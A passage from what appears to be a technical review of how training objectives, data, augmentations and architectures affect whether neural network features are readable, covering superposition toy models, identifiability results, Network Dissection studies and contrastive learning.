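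Most of the residual stream may still have arbitrary coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared independently trained transformers and found that their residual streams differed by a rotation close to uniformly random. One rotation, fitted to a single batch of activations, was enough to move SAE features and steering vectors (directions that change a model's behavior when added to its activations) from one model to another without retraining. The algebra predicts this if nothing fixes the coordinates. The finding may also be compatible with the Adam result, if the optimizer singles out only a small share of the coordinates.

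### How the error determines which features form

The objective has a much more direct influence on which features a network learns. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe the process for networks with one hidden layer and very small initial weights. At first, every neuron is dormant, meaning that it contributes almost nothing to the output. The remaining error on an input $x$ is $r(x) = y(x) - f(x)$, the target minus the network's current output. Each dormant neuron gradually changes its weights to raise its utility,

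$$U_i = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ f_i(x) \cdot r(x) \right],$$

where $f_i(x)$ is what neuron $i$ would add to the output. Utility is high if the neuron's contribution matches the error that the rest of the network leaves. Eventually one neuron grows large enough to matter, the loss drops sharply, and the active neurons readjust. This leaves a new error for the remaining dormant neurons to match, and the cycle repeats.

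Changing the target $y$ changes the error that remains, which changes the features the network learns. Whether people would recognize a feature plays no part in this process. When Kunin and colleagues applied the theory to networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face), the features were waves of different frequencies, which few people would think of using to add numbers. The networks learned the waves with the largest coefficients first.

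The account covers squared error in shallow networks, and Kunin and colleagues' proof that it matches real training applies to only one very simple type of network. Simon and colleagues write that no unified framework yet explains how networks learn their tasks. Even so, the simple case shows how an objective can select features without including a term for readability.

### When two features share a neuron

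A network may have more useful features than neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues built a small model of this problem. The input is a list of $n$ features, each of which is usually zero. The network compresses them into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover the original list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \mathbb{E} \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

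The importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ adds to the loss. Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the $m$ most important features and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, it still keeps only $m$ features if all the features are active most of the time. As the features become active less often, the network starts to store extra ones in overlapping directions, first in opposite pairs and then in more complicated arrangements.

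The smallest case has two features, one dimension and no bias ($b = 0$). Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1 when it is active. The network could keep only the first feature, with $W = [1, 0]$. It then recovers $x_1$ perfectly and always outputs 0 for $x_2$. The average of $x_2^2$ is 1/3 when the feature is active, so the loss is

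$$L_{\text{drop}} = \frac{I_2\, p}{3}.$$

Alternatively, the network could store both in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. The output for the first feature is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and for the second $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Three inputs show what happens:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Stored value $h$ | Output | Error on each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0, 0 |
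| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) | 0, 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.6, 0.6 |

The output is perfect unless both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. In that case, both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages

$$\int_0^1 m^2 \cdot 2(1 - m)\, dm = \frac{1}{6},$$

so the loss is

$$L_{\text{both}} = \frac{p^2 (I_1 + I_2)}{6}.$$

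Dropping the second feature is better only if $L_{\text{drop}} < L_{\text{both}}$, which simplifies to

$$\frac{I_2}{I_1} < \frac{p}{2 - p}.$$

| Probability that a feature is active | The network should drop the second feature if its importance is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of the first's |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 5.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% |

If both features are always active, sharing never lowers the loss. If each is active a tenth of the time ($p = 0.1$), dropping the second feature gives a lower loss than sharing only when that feature's importance is close to zero. When both importances are 1, the loss is 0.033 with the second feature dropped and 0.0033 with sharing.

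In this model, $p$ comes from the data and the importances come from the objective. No one writes down importances for a real network, but a feature's importance is roughly how much the loss would rise without it. For example, two one-neuron networks might train on the same photographs, with fur and shadows each appearing in a tenth of them. The first learns to name animals, and shadows matter 2% as much as fur, so its neuron tracks fur and ignores shadows. The second also has to estimate distances between objects, and shadows matter half as much as fur, so its neuron goes up for fur and down for shadows. The second network's neuron is harder to read because it represents more of the picture.

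A narrow objective could therefore produce cleaner neurons because it makes fewer features worth keeping. The diversity hypothesis, which researchers proposed for game-playing agents, instead links readable features to varied training data. When Elhage and colleagues varied the importance and frequency of two features, the best arrangement switched suddenly from dropping a feature to having it share a dimension, or from sharing to giving it a dimension of its own. A small change to an objective might therefore have no effect on a feature, or might completely change how the network stores it.

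In this model, the loss doesn't favor aligning features with individual neurons, because replacing $W$ with $QW$ leaves $W^\top W$ and the loss unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore also studied a model with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Each feature was 80% as important as the one before. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were active often, but most neurons represented mixtures when features were very rarely active. In between, the same network contained both kinds of neuron, and those that represented the most important features tended to represent nothing else. So when the hidden layer has a nonlinearity, the objective may help determine which features get their own neurons.

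Changing the loss can also change how much features overlap. Overlap makes a network easier to fool, because a small change to one feature also affects the output for another. In the toy model, vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. When Elhage and colleagues trained the network to resist attacks, superposition decreased, but it disappeared only when the attacks were 80% as large as the input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used the same kind of model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and also found that changing either superposition or robustness changes the other.

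Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. For example, real features aren't independent, and the toy networks treated related features differently, tending to overlap those that never occur together and keep apart those that do. But the practical problem seems to extend to large models. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that overlap also creates misleading connections between features, and that these are a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than why it gave one particular answer.

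### What a perfectly trained network must recover

Another line of theory treats the data as generated from a few hidden variables, or latents, such as an object's size, position and color. An unknown process $g$ turns the latents $z$ into an observation $x = g(z)$, such as an image. Training identifies the latents if every network that reaches the lowest possible loss recovers them, apart from some known ambiguity.

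For contrastive learning, Zimmermann and colleagues proved such a result in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021). Their assumptions are specific:

- The latents lie on the surface of a sphere, possibly one with many dimensions, and are spread evenly over it.
- The two members of a matching pair have nearby latents, scattered equally in all directions according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere.
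- The process $g$ loses no information, so in principle the latents can be worked out from the observation.

Under these conditions, a network that minimizes InfoNCE recovers the latents up to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection). Roughly, the loss is lowest when distances between representations match distances between latents, and rotations and reflections are the only linear maps that preserve all distances. The dot-product algebra allows the same ambiguity.

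Reizinger and colleagues proved a corresponding result for classification in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024). For data from a process they specify, minimizing cross-entropy on almost any classification task recovers the latents up to a linear transformation, so the recovered latents may be stretched and skewed as well as rotated. The result applies to the layer just before the class scores, in a network that has reached the best possible loss. It is more surprising than the previous result because training on labels does not directly reward distinctions within a class, so a classifier might be expected to lose most of the latents.

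These theorems describe what information a network represents, but they don't establish whether each neuron matches a single latent. If the latents are size and brightness, a network with two neurons could satisfy the classification theorem with one neuron for size plus brightness and another for size minus brightness. A probe would recover both properties perfectly, but neither neuron would have a simple name. The theorems also don't require the latents to be properties people have words for.

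Stronger assumptions can remove some of the ambiguity. *InfoNCE* (2024), a paper on the gap between this theory and practice, allows some latents to vary more than others between the two members of a pair. Cropping a photograph, for instance, may change an object's position a lot and its color very little. The paper modifies the loss so that each latent can have its own weight, and proves that the network can then mix only latents with equal weights. If all the weights differ, each latent gets its own coordinate, up to a change of sign. This works because the modified loss, unlike ordinary InfoNCE, is not the same in every rotated coordinate system.

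With an ordinary loss, researchers have to find the right directions after training. An SAE does this by assuming that only a few features are active at once. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims about language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn that readable SAE features may be neither unique nor the variables that produced the data. They also note that testing whether sentiment and topic vary independently requires data in which one changes and the other doesn't. A training objective can't make up for a lack of such data.

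### Same output, different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents networks with the same loss whose features apparently differ by more than a linear change such as rotation. The identifiability theorems suggest that they shouldn't. The networks are small enough to inspect completely. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its color, so running it on every pixel draws one picture. Researchers can draw each hidden neuron's activations as a picture too.

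The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and an algorithm mutated the networks that drew them to produce the next set. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull, though nobody had set a target image. Kumar and colleagues then converted the same architecture to ordinary layers, gave it random weights, and trained it with SGD to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

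In the evolved network, left-right symmetry persists from an early layer, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network has no clearly symmetric patterns until the output layer. Its neurons form an irregular patchwork, and changing any one weight distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, in which the network handles one regularity through several separate mechanisms and things that should be independent interfere with each other. They found the same contrast for two other images. Any loss that depends only on the output would give both skull networks essentially the same score.

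Rotation can hide readable features, but it doesn't seem to explain the difference between the trained network and the evolved one. Kumar and colleagues consider it unlikely that the trained network contains the same neat features in a rotated form, because its neurons contain fine, high-frequency patterns that look nothing like parts of a skull. They also examined the activations along the directions of greatest variation instead of neuron by neuron, and changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disorganized, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

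But the comparison doesn't isolate the objective. The evolved network had no fixed target, people chose its ancestors, its structure grew over time, and symmetry appeared in its ancestry long before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning was especially important. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues kept a fixed target and gradient-based training but changed the wiring. When they kept the evolved network's sparse connections and retrained the other weights, some symmetric features appeared. They also took a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features clearer.

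To measure the effect, they changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Their pruning method gave networks in which some weights passed this test for all three images. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights scored zero. For each image, the score peaked at a particular network depth and dropped in shallower or deeper networks. Gradient descent can find partly organized solutions, but it never reached the evolved ones.

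Human taste may not be essential either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people. In a resulting network that drew a skull, changing weights altered the picture fairly smoothly, and most results still looked like skulls. But the weights did not correspond to neat changes such as a mouth opening.

How a network represents a function can affect how much it forgets when training continues. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026), who also co-wrote the original paper, test this with the function $y = |x|$. In a network built by hand to treat both sides alike, changing one weight changes the slope on both sides. An ordinary trained network can fit the same points with separate pieces. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained both kinds of network on a new slope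 and then on the old one, using only inputs with $x \geq 0$, and measured the error for $x < 0$. The hand-built networks forgot much less, although a large enough change in slope could break their organization too. Evolved image networks showed a similar advantage. A loss that made new networks copy the well-organized internal representations also reduced forgetting, so an objective can favor such representations if it scores a network's internals as well as its output.

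It is less clear whether large language models are fractured in this way. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as evidence of separate mechanisms for the same arithmetic. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but we can't tell from answers to a handful of prompts whether the mechanisms merged or training only covered more cases.

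In contrast, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that next-token training led transformers to represent different parts of the process that generated the data in separate subspaces of their activations. The paper's theory correctly predicted how many dimensions the networks would use and how activations would be arranged within each subspace. The networks showed this tendency early in training, even when it made their predictions less accurate, and recurrent networks did the same. The paper says it is plausible that larger models do this too, but finding the subspaces in one would require new tools because they need not line up with individual neurons.

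## Image classification and early self-supervised tasks

Computer vision offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison of training objectives. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared versions of AlexNet trained on different tasks by counting the concepts that had a detector in the last convolutional layer, a comparison that Zhou and colleagues later extended. Some of the networks had learned from labels and others from self-supervised tasks, in which the targets come from the data itself. In colorization, for example, the network has to restore the color removed from a photograph.

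| Training task | What the network had to do | What its neurons detected |
|---|---|---|
| Scene labels (Places365) | Name the type of place, out of 365 | More concepts than with any other task, including many objects |
| Object labels (ImageNet) | Name the main object, out of 1,000 | Fewer concepts than with scene labels |
| Sound | Predict the background sound from a video frame | Some objects and parts |
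| Jigsaw puzzle | Work out how shuffled pieces of an image fit together | Some objects and parts, such as heads |
| Colorization | Restore the color of a gray photograph | Mostly textures, almost no colors |
| Tracking | Recognize the same patch as it moves through a video | Mostly textures |

Zhou and colleagues tested twelve self-supervised networks, which had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues say that none of them came close to the networks trained on ImageNet or Places. Eleven of the twelve used AlexNet or a design derived from it, so architecture is unlikely to explain the gap. The training data might explain some of it, because tasks such as tracking need video, whereas the classifiers were trained on photographs.

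The effect of the labels is also hard to separate from the effect of the photographs. Scene and object classifiers minimize the same cross-entropy loss. A scene label carries at most $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits, slightly less than the 10 bits of an ImageNet label, so the scene networks didn't get their extra detectors from more informative labels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that object detectors are useful for recognizing scenes because a scene consists of several objects. But a photograph of a scene such as a kitchen also shows many objects, while each ImageNet photograph focuses on one. Broden, the set of labeled images used to count the detectors, takes all its scene labels and many of its object labels from a collection of scene photographs, which may favor networks trained on scenes.

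Contrastive learning and other methods that produce much better features have since replaced the self-supervised tasks in this comparison. In the original tests, a simple classifier was much less accurate with the self-supervised networks' activations than with the supervised networks'. The self-supervised networks may therefore have had few object detectors because they had learned little about objects in any form, whether in single neurons or spread over many. The comparison provides little evidence about learning without labels in general.

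### Do neurons represent what the task requires?

Bau, Zhou and their co-workers propose that this pattern arises because neurons come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. This fits several of the cases. People and cars make recognizable sounds, so detecting them helps to predict a soundtrack. Knowing how the parts of an object fit together helps to reassemble a jigsaw puzzle. Texture may be enough to track a patch or color a lawn.

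Training on image captions fits this pattern too. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a newer type of convolutional network, from random weights on photographs with five captions each, together with a second network that turned its features into sentences. The ResNet developed many object detectors, as one would expect if the captions name the objects in the picture. Object detectors can evidently form without a fixed list of classes. However, the number of detectors can't be compared directly with AlexNet's, because both the architecture and the photographs were different.

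Colorization fits the explanation less well than it seems to. The network has to predict colors, such as green for grass and blue for the sky, but its input is gray, so no neuron can respond directly to color. The missing color detectors are therefore better evidence about the input than about the objective. A more careful explanation would be that neurons represent properties that are both visible in the input and useful for the output.

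Even this version is hard to test with the existing results, because the researchers explained each network's detectors after seeing them. If the tracking network had developed object detectors, they could have said that tracking requires recognizing objects. A stronger test would be to predict which detectors a network will develop on a new task before training it.

### Object detectors in a scene classifier

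A detector might also match a concept without helping the network do its task. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on the 365 scene types. They updated the scoring method to use concept labels from an image-segmentation model. They found detectors for 51 types of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors among the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer.

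One neuron responded to airplanes, although no training label named them. The scene labels included airfields, hangars and runways, but pictures of these don't always contain an airplane. The researchers tested the neuron on ImageNet, which the network had never trained on. A cut-off on its activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which gives airplanes and non-airplanes equal weight.

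Bau and colleagues switched off neurons and measured how well the network could still tell each type of scene from all the others. The four neurons that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Neurons switched off, out of 512 | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
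| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the four most important neurons reduced accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0%. On average across scene types, removing a scene's 20 most important neurons reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points. So the network relied mostly on about 4% of the layer's neurons to recognize any one type of scene. Neurons that mattered for many types of scene matched named concepts more closely than neurons that mattered for one type or none. This supports the idea that the task favors readable parts, such as trees, that the network can reuse for many scenes.

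The word "detector" overstates how selective these neurons are. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, looked at responses to whole sets of images instead of only the strongest examples. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, 59 of the 60 images that most activated one neuron showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch pictures, and 72 monarch pictures didn't activate the neuron at all. They also examined the neurons with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks, two of them trained on scenes. Bus pictures activated these neurons more on average, but many pictures of other things activated them as strongly.

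Some of their figures look bad because each class is rare. At the butterfly neuron's best cut-off, over 99% of the images it picked out were not monarchs. Bau and colleagues' airplane neuron would do about as badly on that measure. Suppose it correctly classifies 85.6% of airplane pictures and 85.6% of other pictures. In 100,000 ImageNet pictures, about 200 would show airplanes, and the neuron would pick out 171 of those and 14,371 others. About 99% of its selections would be wrong, although it is clearly informative about airplanes. The monarchs that the butterfly neuron missed are a more serious problem, because the rarity of the class doesn't explain them. A neuron named after an object in these networks usually tracks something correlated with the object rather than the object itself.

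Gale and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. When researchers trained these networks to recall lists of words, some neurons responded more to every example of a particular letter or word than to anything else. No such neurons appeared when the networks learned the words one at a time. The proposed explanation is that recalling a list requires a network to hold several words at once, and spread-out representations of different words would blend together. An image classifier only has to identify one picture at a time. This is one of the few cases where a change of task seems to have made features more localized, but the recurrent networks were tiny compared with AlexNet, which could partly explain the contrast.

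### Objects in an image generator

Networks may be able to learn object detectors without labels. Bau and colleagues also studied a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Their generator learned from unlabeled photographs of kitchens. In its fifth layer, 19 neurons matched whole objects, 41 matched parts of objects, six matched colors and one matched a material. Object detectors were most common in the last convolutional layers of the scene classifier, but in the middle layers of the generator. A generator's neurons act before it produces the image, so a neuron that matches ovens is part of the process that draws them.

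Switching a generator's neurons on or off directly tests whether they do what their names suggest. In a generator trained on pictures of churches, researchers switched off the 20 neurons that best matched trees. Over 10,000 images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. When the researchers forced 20 door neurons to be active at one location, a door of a suitable size and style usually appeared if the location was on a building. They found it almost impossible to add a door to a tree or the sky.

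The features were only partly localized. Turning off the 20 best tree neurons left almost half of the tree pixels in place. A cut-off on one window neuron's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a kitchen would have a large window, but the generator also produced large windows when that neuron was inactive, so other neurons must be able to produce them.

The generator shows that an objective can produce object neurons without labels, and it makes it more likely that some of AlexNet's object detectors came from the scene photographs. But it can't show which objective produces more of them, because the classifier was trained on hundreds of kinds of places and the generator only on kitchens, which contain fewer types of object. The architectures were also very different. The generator had more neurons for parts than for whole objects, and one possible explanation is that drawing a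 chair requires getting its legs right while recognizing a room does not. The same group had offered this kind of explanation for the AlexNet results, and it has the same weakness here.

### Changing the network but not the task

The number of detectors also changes a great deal when the task stays the same. Zhou and colleagues ranked five architectures by the number of concepts detected in their last convolutional layer:

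$$\text{ResNet} > \text{DenseNet} > \text{VGG} > \text{GoogLeNet} > \text{AlexNet}$$

Deeper networks generally had more detectors, but the layers differ in width, and VGG had the most detectors per neuron. Across these architectures, networks trained on Places had more detectors than those trained on ImageNet, which is stronger evidence of a difference between scene and object training than a result from AlexNet alone.

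Within AlexNet, training details such as batch normalization and dropout also changed the detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lowers the detector count because it removes differences in scale between neurons, which makes it easier for the network to rotate its features during training. If so, the features may still exist along directions that Network Dissection doesn't measure. Changing the random starting weights had little effect, so chance probably doesn't explain the larger gaps between tasks.

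Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer produced more detectors, but going beyond 768 neurons, to 1,024 or 2,048, added few. AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or the task may not reward separating more. The second explanation would mean that the training objective limits how many readable neurons a wider layer can provide. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### What remains after a change of task

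Fine-tuning shows whether a new task replaces the features from an old one. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet objects and continued training it on Places scenes, then did the reverse with a second network. Of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer, 139 (54%) kept the same concept in the first network and 135 (53%) did in the second.

The neurons that changed often came to detect something similar to what they had detected before. Of the 117 that changed between objects and scenes, 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture, 18 similar colors and 13 a similar type of object. Only eight had no clear connection to their earlier concept. A neuron for white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog neurons came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. In the opposite direction, several neurons became dog detectors, as might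 be expected because ImageNet contains many dogs.

The task or its photographs still affected the whole layer. The number of object detectors fell slowly when networks moved from scenes to objects. In the other direction, it dropped at first and then kept rising. But the fine-tuned networks were almost as accurate as networks trained from scratch, and about half of their neurons still had concepts from the earlier task. Two networks can therefore have the same final objective and similar accuracy but different features because their training started differently. A developer's choice of first objective may matter as much as the choice of final objective.

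### Larger and newer vision models

In the AlexNet era, researchers could reasonably hope that bigger networks would be easier to read, since having more neurons reduces the need for features to share them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. For each neuron, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it and nine that barely did, then judged which of two new images would activate it more. The study covered 767 neurons in nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to a ConvNeXt with 89 million.

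Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the most recent architectures did slightly worse. A ResNet-50 trained on about a million labeled images scored much the same as one trained to match 400 million images with captions, although both the objective and the amount of data differed.

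The 80% figure overstates how readable the neurons are, because the test used the images that activated each neuron most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply, and many neurons that had seemed clear no longer did.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a model of image similarity to make a larger comparison. The model's scores for the original networks correlated at 0.98 with the human results. They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. GoogLeNet again scored highest, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have less readable neurons, with a correlation of −0.54. Much of the difference between networks came from a group of neurons that were close to unreadable. Wider layers scored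 better, in line with the AlexNet result.

They also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over ImageNet. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass and then declined as accuracy improved, although the objective, data and architecture stayed the same. They suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as colors and basic shapes, and then replaces them with more complex ones. Network Dissection, by contrast, reports that object detectors began to appear in AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass over its 2.4 million training photographs of scenes. Two of its neurons detected roads before they detected cars and airplanes. So a measure that rewards similar-looking images can fall while a count of named objects rises.

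*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the exact rankings. It repeated the human test on two of the 2023 models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each neuron's range. These images reveal almost nothing about what the neuron detects, so participants should have been guessing. They were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably because they could rule out the image that resembled the weak examples. The original scores were 83% and 80%, so the transformer exceeded its baseline by more than the ResNet-50 did. The automated score uses the same kind of choice and may have the same problem.

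Colin and colleagues designed a test without this shortcut and applied it to SAE features instead of neurons. Participants saw examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, features from a small transformer trained on labels scored 80.3, and those from a larger one scored 86. Participants' descriptions of the larger model's features also agreed slightly more with each other, but they fitted the images no better. This suggests that size can help a little, though the comparison covers only one pair of models. Across six models, the study found no significant correlation between readability and ImageNet accuracy. The estimate for the clicking test was −0.48, close to the result from the 835 models, but six models are too few to tell a correlation of that size from chance. The larger supervised transformer also had more readable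 features than four newer models of the same size trained without class labels, but those models differed in training data as well as objective.

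## Contrastive learning on images, text and sound

A contrastive loss rewards a network for representing properties that stay the same within a matching pair and vary between pairs. Developers can therefore change which features the network learns by changing how they make the pairs, even with the same loss formula.

SimCLR, a common method for images, makes two altered copies, called views, of each photograph by randomly cropping it and distorting its colors. The shape of a dog's ears usually survives these changes, but the exact shade of its coat doesn't. CLIP pairs each photograph with its caption, so the two share the properties that captions tend to mention.

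### How augmentation suppresses features

The random changes that produce the views are called augmentations. Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, explain their effect with a simple model of the data, in which each input is

$$x = Mz + \xi.$$

The columns of $M$ are patterns, and $z$ lists which patterns are present. Almost all of its entries are zero. The noise $\xi$ covers every pixel and is much stronger overall than the patterns. The noise differs in every image, so a network can use it to match an image with an unaltered copy. The augmentation prevents this by assigning each pixel at random to one of two views and doubling the values that remain in each view.

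Leaving aside its activation function, a neuron with weights $w$ adds the product of its readings on the two views to their similarity. If the views are identical, the noise contributes $(w \cdot \xi)^2$, which is positive for almost any choice of weights. If $D$ selects the pixels in the first view, the average contribution after the split is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,2w \cdot (D\xi) \;\times\; 2w \cdot ((I - D)\xi)\,\right] = 0,$$

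because the views share no pixels and the noise in different pixels is independent. A pattern spread over many pixels survives the split. Suppose that a pattern has the value 0.5 on each of four pixels, the neuron's weights are the same, and each view gets two of the pixels. The reading is then 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1 on both views, just as it was on the whole image.

Wen and Li proved that, under their assumptions, a network with one hidden layer learns the noise in its data without augmentation and the patterns with it. They call this effect of augmentation feature decoupling. Color in real photographs acts like the noise, since two crops of one picture often have similar colors. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the networks learned dense mixtures of color features if cropping was the only augmentation. With color distortion added, neurons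 in AlexNet's second to fifth layers were active on fewer images, and visualizations showed clearer edges and shapes. Networks trained on labels had sparse activations with or without augmentation.

So changing the augmentations made neurons more selective while the loss formula, architecture and photographs stayed the same. But a selective neuron may still be hard to name, because a neuron that is rarely active can respond to several unrelated things. Wen and Li also found that a supervised network had similar shape features to a contrastive one but many more color features. They used color distortion only for the contrastive network, so the difference may come from the distortion rather than the labels.

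Augmentation affects which features survive, but not whether they line up with neurons. Rotating the representations leaves the ordinary contrastive loss unchanged. Non-negative contrastive learning removes this freedom by requiring every entry of a representation to be zero or positive. Training pushes the similarity of unrelated images down, and with no negative entries the lowest possible value is zero. The sum

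$$u \cdot v = u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_n v_n$$

reaches zero only if no neuron is active for both images. The loss now favors separate neurons for unrelated images, and rotating (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) is no longer possible. People may still have no name for what activates each neuron.

### Contrastive and supervised networks

If augmentation suppresses a property, the network may still represent it in earlier layers. In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) trained six ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, three with SimCLR and three with labels. They compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same images have similar activations in both layers. CKA uses only the products $XX^\top$, where each row of $X$ holds the activations for one image,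 so rotating the activation space doesn't change the score. Two layers can therefore get a perfect score even if their individual neurons respond to different things.

The middle layers of the SimCLR and supervised networks were very similar. A ResNet is made of blocks that each add something to a running total, and the totals were similar even though the individual blocks added different things. The networks diverged quickly in the last few layers. SimCLR's representations of two views of the same image became more alike, while the supervised network grouped images by class. The supervised networks trained for fewer passes over the data and with weaker augmentations, so the objective was not the only difference. But the pattern suggests that the objective has the largest effect in the last layer, where most neuron-labeling studies in computer vision have been done.

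Contrastive networks also group images by class to some extent, which is surprising because they never see the labels. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, offer a partial explanation. An ordinary contrastive loss pushes apart all unrelated images, including two photographs of different dogs. They compare a common version of it with a supervised version that pushes apart only images from different classes. With $C$ classes of equal size, the two losses differ by at most

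$$\log\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{C - 1}\right),$$

which is 0.60 for ten classes and 0.007 for a thousand. With many classes, few of the images that the loss pushes apart belong to the same class, so including them hardly matters.

The bound holds for any division of the images into groups of equal size, even an arbitrary one, so it can't explain why the groups that form match human categories. The augmentations, the architecture and the photographs must contribute to that match. Luthra and co-workers also show that the supervised version of the loss is lowest when all views of an image have the same representation, which then contains no information about anything the augmentation changes. Like the identifiability theorems, this result describes a perfect minimum that real networks may not reach.

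*Inter-model Interpretability* (Mustapha, Khreich and Masri, 2022) tested whether these networks have nameable neurons. It applied the updated version of Network Dissection to 13 self-supervised networks, one supervised network and one with random weights. Some of the self-supervised networks were trained with contrastive methods, and others by sorting images into clusters. All 15 networks were ResNet-50s, and all the trained ones learned from ImageNet photographs, so this comparison is better controlled than the one from 2017.

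Most of the trained networks had detectors for a similar number of concepts. The supervised network and two self-supervised ones, BYOL and DeepCluster v2, each had detectors for about 90. Labels therefore don't seem necessary for learning detectors for many concepts, and the large gap in 2017 probably came from weaker self-supervised tasks such as colorization. The supervised network had more neurons that matched some concept, over 800 of 2,048, compared with fewer than 700 in the other two.

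SimCLR was the exception, with detectors for fewer concepts than the random network, whose few matches were coincidences with common regions such as sky and floor. SimCLR's networks still classify images well, so their features may lie along directions that don't line up with neurons, or may track things missing from the list of concepts. The contrastive loss alone can't be the cause, because MoCo v2 uses much the same loss and had detectors for more concepts than almost any other network. Training details such as the augmentations, or the small extra network that these methods place before the loss, may matter more than whether the objective is contrastive or supervised.

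### Supervised and self-supervised models of sound

Audio models show a larger difference between training with and without labels. Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) described the neurons of three transformers in *AND* (Audio Network Dissection). One language model captioned sound clips, and another summarized what the captions of each neuron's most activating clips had in common. One transformer, AST, had learned from labels throughout. The other two started as copies of BEATs, which learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of a recording. That task is not contrastive, so the study is evidence about the effect of labels rather than of contrastive learning. The researchers then used labels to train every layer of one BEATs copy, but only a final classifier for the other, keeping the rest of the network frozen.

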